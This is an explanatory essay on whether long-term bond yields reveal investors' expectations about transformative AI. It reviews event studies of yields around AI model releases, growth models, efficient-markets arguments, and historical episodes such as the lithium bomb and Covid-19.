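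Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the fall in AI stocks in early November to test whether spending on data centres had been holding yields up. Investors were worried that new restrictions would slow the building of data centres, so yields should have dropped too, but they hardly moved. The test covered a short period, though, and yields fell for eight trading days in a row later that month, so bond investors may have been slow to react.

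### Yields around the release of AI models

Andrews and Farboodi looked at what happened to yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. This approach avoids having to explain every movement in yields over four years. If investors learned something about the future of AI on those dates, and cared about it, long-term yields should have moved more than usual.

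The study covers up to 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side of each release. These periods often overlap, especially in 2025, so one day might fall a week after one release and two weeks before another. A regression separates the effects:

Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j · 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t

Here Δy_t is the change in a yield on day t, and τ runs through the release dates. The indicator equals 1 if day t is j days after release τ (or before it, if j is negative), and 0 otherwise. Each α_j is the typical one-day change in yields j days from a release. Adding up these daily changes gives the total movement.

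In a simple average across AI model releases, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. In the regression, the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders see models early. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

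Next, the study sorted the releases by whether they brought news of faster or slower AI progress, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around those 17 releases.

To check whether chance could explain these results, Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests. In the first, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. In the second, they kept the release dates but shifted the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. They are corrected for the number of different bonds in the study.

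| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the faster releases over the shorter period and weaker elsewhere. Yields also tended to fall more over the shorter period when a release brought the forecast forward by more. For 20-year Treasuries, the rank correlation was 0.59 over the shorter period but only 0.17 over the longer one.

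The pattern held in several other checks. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank might have skewed the result, since it happened four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. Yields also fell around faster releases in each of the three calendar periods, and the study found similar results after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

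There is still reason for doubt, because neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually over most of the same periods. Good news about AI and lower interest rates should both have helped Nvidia, so it is odd that bond investors reacted and Nvidia's shareholders apparently didn't.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, but the 30-year yield rose by more than a point between January 2023 and January 2026, so other factors would have had to raise it by more than four points. Perhaps some of the declines reversed after six weeks or had nothing to do with AI.

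Andrews and Farboodi are cautious for a similar reason. In a simple model where everyone shares in total consumption, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that probability would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start by putting it at almost 3% a year. That is about what the Cotra timelines imply and far more than Chow and colleagues thought was consistent with the low yields of early 2023.

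It is also puzzling that yields didn't rise around the 13 "slower" releases. The study's tentative explanation is that these releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 also rose around the slower releases, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 around the faster ones.

The paper concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. It leaves open whether they expect slower growth, because the fall in yields could have several other explanations.

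### Open models and the October scare

All the models in that sample are closed, meaning that their developers don't release the trained parameters, or weights. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 24 closed and 23 open models. From 15 trading days before the typical release to 15 trading days after it, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 points for open ones. For all the models combined, the effect was close to zero.

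It isn't clear why yields would rise around open models. These models may spread the gains from AI more widely, or encourage companies to borrow for their own computing equipment. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, or between models near the frontier and those further behind. In some tests the rise around open models was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields, so the finding that yields fell around closed models is more secure.

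The two studies disagree on whether yields moved differently after releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward than after those that pushed them back. That difference was the pattern that best connected the fall in yields to AI progress, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their list. With so few releases, a change in the sample or the method can easily alter the answer.

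Bad news about AI can lower yields as well. On 15 October 2026, a scare about AI made investors worry about economic growth, and the 30-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points to 5.43%. Yardeni (2026) points out in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that the yield fell despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation, which would normally have pushed it up. A short seller lost about $1.50 on each $100 of bonds that day.

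The Ramsey rule can explain the October fall in yields, since investors who expect slower growth should accept lower yields. It can't easily explain why yields also fell after the release of impressive new models. An investor who shorts bonds because she expects rapid AI progress could therefore lose money after news of either rapid or disappointing progress.

### Why good news about AI could lower yields

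One explanation comes from Maresca's 2026 model, described in Marginal Revolution, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The safe rate depends on how fast the households that price safe bonds expect their own consumption to grow, and AI may leave those households poorer.

Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1, as before, and AI makes shareholders much richer, while the households that price safe bonds lose wages and expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year. The Ramsey rule then gives

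r = 1% + 1 × (−1%) = 0%

however fast the economy as a whole is growing. These households want to save for a poorer future, and they are willing to do so without earning any interest.

Long-term yields fall only slightly in Maresca's model, so a short seller there would mostly lose the cost of holding the position. But shareholders who expect to become rich have a strong reason to borrow from worried households at a rate near zero, and if they borrowed enough, the rate would rise again. The result therefore depends on something limiting their borrowing, such as the risk of borrowing against shares that might crash or lenders' unwillingness to lend more.

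Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations for the fall in yields. One, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, is that rich households save a larger share of what they have, so when AI makes them richer, they save more and interest rates fall, even if everyone else is becoming richer too.

The other explanation is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen after encouraging releases, but the study found no clear change. Corporate bond yields also fell, which safer government debt wouldn't explain by itself.

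Companies' borrowing to build data centres has the opposite effect, and AMRO's results suggest it is already raising yields slightly. Whether long-term yields eventually rise may depend on whether companies' extra borrowing exceeds the extra saving by nervous workers and rich shareholders.

### What the uncertain direction does to the bet

Earlier calculations assumed that yields would rise once investors saw fast growth coming, but an investor who takes Maresca's model seriously can't be sure of that. Suppose she thinks faster growth is equally likely to raise yields or leave them flat, both before and after the transition. Extinction risk still raises yields if investors see it coming, since worries about wages don't make saving more attractive to people who expect to die soon.

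The table shows the chance of foresight she needs to break even, using the payoffs from the earlier worked example. As before, cash earns 4% and the table leaves out the cost of ordinary fluctuations in yields.

| Her chance of transformative AI within ten years | Foresight needed if growth is sure to raise yields | Foresight needed if there is an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | She can't break even |
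| 80% | 16% | 50% |
| 100% | 4% | 27% |

To expect a profit from the short, even someone certain that transformative AI will arrive within ten years must now believe there is more than a one-in-four chance that markets will anticipate it. The required chance would be higher if yields might fall instead of staying flat. A one-percentage-point fall would cost the short seller about $17 per $100 of bonds, roughly as much as fourteen years of carry.

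More confidence about AI can't remove the risk that yields don't rise, because that risk depends on who gains from AI and how much they save. Someone who mainly fears extinction has less reason to worry about the direction of yields. A fixed-rate mortgage avoids the problem, because a borrower doesn't need yields to rise.

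## Whether efficient-markets reasoning applies

Chow and colleagues treated the low yields of early 2023 as evidence against short AI timelines and as an opportunity for anyone who disagreed. Both claims assume that investors who notice a wrong yield can make money by correcting it. If they can't, low yields are weak evidence about AI, and a bet against them may never pay.

### What the hypothesis claims

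The economist Eugene Fama gave the efficient market hypothesis its standard form in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The weak version covers only past prices, the semi-strong version covers all public information, and the strong version adds private information. The argument about AI needs only the semi-strong version, since information about AI progress and the Ramsey rule is public.

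Under the efficient-markets hypothesis, a market may be efficient if enough investors are well informed, even if some are not. Disagreement among investors doesn't make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently judge the evidence better than the judgments reflected in prices. Someone who shorts bonds because of AI is claiming to be one of those investors, at least on this subject.

An efficient price can still turn out badly wrong. If investors correctly judge that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and it then arrives, yields will have been too low in hindsight but efficient at the time.

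In his second review titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) conceded that the extreme version of the hypothesis is "surely false", because gathering information and trading both cost money. He preferred Michael Jensen's version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Yields could therefore be wrong in a market that is efficient in Jensen's sense, as long as correcting them wouldn't be profitable.

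### Testing two things at once

Nobody can test market efficiency by itself. A test has to compare actual prices with the prices that well-informed investors would set, which only a model can supply. If the prices differ, either the investors or the model could be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. He told the interviewer Walker, in *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that you can't call prices efficient "unless you take a stance on what the price should be".

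In early 2023, the 30-year real yield was far below what the essay's model predicted under the Cotra timelines. Investors might have expected AI later than Cotra did, or they might have made a mistake. The model might also overstate how much AI would raise yields, in which case yields could be low even if everyone expected AI soon.

Chow and colleagues mention the joint-hypothesis problem and cite the historical link between yields and later growth as evidence that markets are efficient. The link also supports the Ramsey rule, since the link would be surprising if either the rule or investors' forecasts were badly wrong. But the evidence comes from economies growing by a few per cent a year, so it can't show what investors would do if they expected 30% growth.

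Fama thinks that event studies, which measure how prices react to news, suffer least from this problem. Over a few days, almost any model predicts a normal return close to zero, so the choice of model matters little. Andrews and Farboodi's event study found that yields fell around AI releases, which suggests that bond investors respond to AI, but not in the direction the essay predicted.

### Five conditions for a correction

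The essay's argument depends on informed investors selling bonds until yields are right, which happens only if all the conditions in the table hold.

| Condition | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Somebody knows that yields are too low | Economists disagree about whether AI would raise yields |
| She can trade on it | Very little, if she is a large investor |
| She can hold the position until yields rise | Carry, margin calls and impatient clients |
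| She can use the profit | Extinction or sudden abundance might come first |
| Investors like her have enough capital | The Treasury market is far larger than the funds that share her view |

Trading is the easiest condition to meet, because large investors can sell Treasury futures cheaply. Holding the position is harder, as Shleifer and Vishny showed. If investors expect yields not to rise before the transition, then by backward induction they have no reason to bet.

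The main obstacle for an investor depends on how far away transformative AI is. If it is twenty years away, she will probably have time to enjoy her winnings, but she might have to pay for the short through most of those years. If it is two years away, she can afford to hold the short until then, but yields might not rise before money stops mattering to her.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, investors would correct a wrong yield only about a third of the time. But the conditions are linked. For example, if more people knew that yields were too low, they would have more capital between them and probably wouldn't have to wait as long.

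Even an investor who can hold her position and use the profit needs a correction soon enough to cover her costs. The next table shows how likely a full correction must be each year for her to break even. It uses the earlier figures for a 30-year bond yielding 5.234%, with cash at 4%.

| How far yields are below the right level | Gain per $100 from a correction | Yearly chance needed, carry alone | Yearly chance needed, with fluctuations |
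|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $13.50 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 points | $33 | 4% | 9% |
| 6.5 points | $54 | 2% | 5% |

Small pricing errors can last longer than large ones because traders earn less by correcting them. In the essay's model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only 1.1 points to the 30-year yield. Even if investors were ignoring that chance completely, a short seller would lose money on average if she expected to wait more than about five years for them to notice. Ten-year timelines imply an error of 6.5 points, which would be much harder to sustain.

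### The case for trusting yields

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Halperin says that prices depend on the marginal trader, who is just indifferent between buying and selling. People with strong, well-founded views have the most to gain from trading, so they keep trading until the price no longer looks wrong to them. On this view, market efficiency doesn't require the average investor to have thought hard about AI, and it wouldn't matter much if a survey found that most fund managers ignored it.

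The reward for finding an error would also be large. A trader who captured a thousandth of the roughly $0.8 trillion at stake in the Treasury market would make about $800 million. Many clever people look for such opportunities full time, so anyone who thinks she has found one should ask why the others haven't taken it.

Market prices have sometimes revealed information that officials were trying to keep secret. In the 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, wanted to know which metal fuelled America's new hydrogen bomb. He compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals, and only Lithium Corporation of America stood out. He correctly named lithium in an internal memo, which RAND made him withdraw.

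In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the episode from old newspapers. The company's shares rose from $5.13 at the end of 1953 to $8.88 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb. The shares reached $13.13 on 23 March and ended the year at $28.75, up 461% for the year.

The essay makes this case sound stronger than it is. The shares had gained 73% that year before the test, although the essay says that the 461% rise followed the announcement of the tests. The shares of the three other producers in Newhard's comparison rose by 61% to 64%, although the essay says that other producers' share prices were flat. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain lithium, although the essay says that no public information linked lithium to the bomb.

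Struby (2024, *Explosive returns*) tested whether the rise in late 1953, when Alchian remembered noticing it, was statistically unusual. In a simple model, the rise was unusual from mid-November to mid-December. But the result is weaker if the comparison period ends a month earlier, and if data from later in 1954 are added, the rise is not unusual until the end of March 1954. The company also reported a large increase in revenue on 30 November, so some buyers may have known about its sales rather than the bomb.

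Some investors probably knew something about lithium. But they only had to move the share price of one small company, and they made money within months. The essay's other example, the *Challenger* disaster of January 1986, was even quicker. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the shuttle's faulty boosters, fell much further that day than shares in other contractors, months before the official inquiry reported.

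Halperin thinks secret progress in an AI laboratory would probably affect prices too. He cites research by Suresh Naidu and co-authors, who found that shares in companies that stood to gain from CIA-backed coups rose before the coups. He accepts that ten people in a basement might keep a secret, but the enormous data centres behind today's AI are hard to hide.

Investors have also had more time to consider the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* quoted the essay at length when it came out, so economists and traders who read the blog could have acted on the argument. Halperin said in 2025 that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier, but that the idea was spreading. Even then, the average ten-year growth forecast from investment banks and consultancies had barely changed.

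### Whether traders have a view at all

One reader of the essay argued that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". Share prices are informative because analysts study companies' products and managers, and those who do it well get more money to trade with. If nobody does similar work on AI and interest rates, there are no forecasts for bond prices to reflect.

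Other readers found this hard to believe, given how much attention AI was getting. One pointed out that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had justified its investments in technology companies by predicting something like transformative AI. But that reader also thought that almost nobody in the market had a thirty-year forecast, or expected to do better than chance if they made one.

The original claim is too strong now that strategists at ING and JPMorgan discuss how AI affects yields. But they mostly discuss productivity and borrowing for data centres rather than the chance of 30% growth or extinction. Bond investors can follow AI closely without considering the outcomes the essay's argument depends on.

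Analysts may also have little reason to consider those outcomes. A reader of an appendix to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's essay suggested that markets may be efficient at pricing shares relative to one another but not at setting interest rates. A fund earns money for its clients by finding an undervalued company, but no client pays an analyst to estimate whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and to recommend spending the money if it is high. The argument applies less well to hedge funds, which can profit from a rise in yields without advising anyone to spend more.

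### A poll of savers

Jakob argued that long-term interest rates work like a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe. The world saves between a quarter and a third of its output, or about $30 trillion a year when the essay appeared. Ten million people would each have to spend an extra $30,000 a year to reduce that by 1%. A few thousand investors who expected AI soon couldn't spend enough to do this.

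But as Maresca's reply to Jakob showed, bond yields could rise as soon as traders expected people to save less, before they actually did. One of the essay's authors added that prices can move without any trading, since everyone may revise their view of the right price at once.

This works if most investors accept the forecast. If they don't, they will buy the bonds that believers sell, because higher yields look like a bargain to them. Halperin himself describes asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by their wealth and their tolerance for risk. If both groups are equally willing to take risks, the market yield is

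y = w·y_B + (1 − w)·y_O

where w is the believers' share of all capital, y_B is the yield they think is right, and y_O is the yield everyone else thinks is right. If believers own 1% of the capital and think yields should be 6.5 points higher, they raise the yield by only 0.065 points. To raise it by three points, they would need 46% of the capital. The best-informed traders therefore determine the price only if they are rich, borrow heavily or persuade others.

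The Federal Reserve's bond purchases give a rough idea of how much money it takes to move yields. Economists commonly estimate that its purchase of $600 billion of Treasuries in 2010 and 2011 lowered the ten-year yield by about 0.2 percentage points. If selling raises yields as much as buying lowers them, a rise of three percentage points would have taken about $9 trillion of sales. It would take more now, because the Treasury market has more than tripled since then.

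Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, was the largest obvious source of capital for this view. Halperin says a debate with Aschenbrenner inspired the essay, and that Aschenbrenner later cited it when predicting that interest rates would rise as bond traders came to expect transformative AI. The fund had about $1.5 billion in 2025 and $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. If it had used the full $45 billion to short Treasuries at four times leverage, its $180 billion of sales would have raised yields by about 0.06 percentage points based on the 2010–11 estimate, and by less in today's larger market.

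Markets can correct themselves when investors who are right grow richer and gain more influence on prices. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund was an example as it grew, but it then lost most of its gains within weeks. Son reports that it had to sell all its leveraged share positions at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. By early August, the fund had returned with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*). Aschenbrenner is now considering a return to leveraged trading (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*).

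### The dispute over early 2020

Readers of the essay also argued about whether markets had reacted too slowly to Covid-19. Some had followed the virus closely and thought they had seen the pandemic coming before investors did. The dates below come from their exchange, except for that of the stock market record.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people should worry about the virus |
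| 6 February | A Vox journalist publishes a warning and discusses with housemates what to stock up on |
| 12 February | The Dow Jones index of American shares closes at a record high |
| 16–17 February | Several people warn of a pandemic on Twitter, and some of those worried buy put options |
| 20 February | American shares begin to fall sharply |
| 21 February | For the first time, at least three countries besides China each report ten or more new cases in a day |
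| About 12 March | Most of the public catches up, according to a defender of the market |

The journalist considered this a clear case of markets doing worse than her friends. In early February, her friends still thought that governments would probably contain the virus, but she argued that the growing risk that governments would fail should already have pushed share prices down.

The market's defender replied that the Dow had stopped rising in early January and that most of the people now claiming foresight had been only days ahead of the market. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, just one participant had given the virus more than a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people. Another reader thought investors had sensibly waited for evidence of the virus spreading outside China and sold as soon as they got it.

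The record high in share prices on 12 February 2020 counts against the claim that shares had already priced in the danger. But the ten-year Treasury yield had already fallen from about 1.9% at the start of January to 1.5% at the end, partly because of the virus. And someone who bought American shares on 20 February was about 20% ahead when the essay appeared, so it isn't obvious how far shares should have fallen. The joint-hypothesis problem prevents either side from proving its case, because nobody can say what the right price was in early February.

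Even if investors reacted slowly, they were only weeks late. People who bought put options in mid-February had made large profits by the end of March, and they could still spend the money. The episode suggests that a small group can notice a danger before most investors do, but not that most investors can overlook one for ten years.

### Corrections that take years

Halperin concedes that mispricing lasts longer when a correction takes years. His example is the betting market on a presidential election four years away, and simple arithmetic shows how large the errors there can be.

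Suppose a contract pays $1 if a hopeless candidate wins an election four years away, and it trades at 5 cents. Someone who bets against the candidate puts up 95 cents and gets $1 back after the election, a return of 1.3% a year, when she could earn 4% in cash. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, the bet beats cash only if the contract trades above 14.5 cents. Three months before the election, that threshold is about 1 cent. The odds can therefore be badly wrong for years even though every serious bettor knows it, and they become more accurate as the election approaches.

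As a second example, a reader of the essay pointed out that people who bet after the 2020 election that Donald Trump wouldn't overturn the result made a lot of money, because too many of his supporters were betting the other way. One of the authors objected that such betting markets are tiny and often limit the size of bets, so the Treasury market should be much harder to beat. The reader answered that prices had been wrong in the same way in cryptocurrency markets without bet limits.

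The bond market is far deeper than election betting markets, and short sellers of bonds earn interest on their cash. But somebody betting on AI has no set date for getting paid, as an election bettor does. Still, investors often have to think decades ahead. Halperin notes that much of the value of shares comes from profits at least ten or twenty years away.

Most of the evidence for efficiency concerns fast reactions, and Fama explained in his 1991 review why slow errors are hard to detect. Suppose a price drifts away from its true value and takes three years to close half the gap. The correlation between one day's return and the next would be about −0.0005, and an economist would need roughly 75,000 years of daily prices to distinguish that from zero. A market could therefore pass every short-term test and still be wrong about AI for a decade. Tests on returns over several years can detect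 such errors better, but there are few independent periods. Fama and Kenneth French found signs of reversals over three to five years in American share prices from 1926 to 1985, but these disappeared when the years up to 1940 were left out.

### What yields show about AI timelines

People who discuss the essay often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that yields are right, that they are wrong but nobody can profit from the error, and that they are wrong and somebody can profit from it.

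If yields are right because investors have weighed the evidence and expect transformative AI to arrive late, people with short timelines should lengthen them. But yields could also be right because AI wouldn't raise them, as in Maresca's 2026 model. Low yields would then not be evidence about when AI will arrive. A short seller has no advantage in either case.

If yields are wrong but trading to correct them isn't profitable, yields are again poor evidence about timelines. The market would still be efficient in Jensen's sense, because nobody could profit from the error, so showing that nobody can beat the market doesn't show that investors have judged AI correctly. Chow and colleagues allow for obstacles to trading, but when they advise people who think the market is wrong, they say little about why a mistaken price would make for a profitable bet. Borrowing may still make sense even when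 trading on the error isn't profitable.

If yields are wrong and somebody can profit from the error, low yields are a reason to trade rather than to change one's mind about AI. But anyone who believes this has to explain why better-funded traders haven't acted. Ignorance was a plausible explanation in January 2023 but is less so after nearly four years of public argument, although few traders may yet take explosive growth seriously.

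An investor who can't tell which of these is true can still estimate how much low yields should change her mind. Let p be her confidence that the public evidence, properly weighed, supports ten-year timelines. Let a be the chance that yields would be low even if it did. If yields would certainly be low when the evidence supports long timelines, Bayes' rule gives her new confidence as

p′ = pa / (pa + 1 − p)

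Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the prospect of AI would raise yields, and a 60% chance that, if so, traders would have pushed them up by now. There is then a 42% chance that yields would have risen, so a is 58%.

| Chance that yields would be low anyway (a) | New confidence, starting from 50% | New confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 58% | 37% | 70% |
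| 90% | 47% | 78% |

Someone undecided about ten-year timelines should almost abandon them if she trusts both the Ramsey rule and the market. With the example's more doubtful figures, she should become somewhat less confident in them. The rise in real yields since 2023 changes this conclusion little, because 3.31% is still far below the roughly 8% that ten-year timelines implied when the essay appeared.

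Halperin finds market prices most useful as evidence against very short timelines, such as forecasts of general AI by 2027, because markets work better over short periods. This argument is reasonable if other investors would see the change coming, since a trader who expects it within two years doesn't have to pay carry for long. It is less convincing if the change would be sudden, because the trader might not be able to use her profit.

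He also says that yields were especially useful before ChatGPT, when few people were studying AI timelines and other forecasts were scarce. But if few people were studying the subject, few bond traders were either, so yields probably contained less information about AI then than they do now. Halperin himself considers transformative AI substantially more likely than prices imply, so he doesn't defer to the market completely, and he has moved at least half of his working time from monetary policy to the economics of AI.
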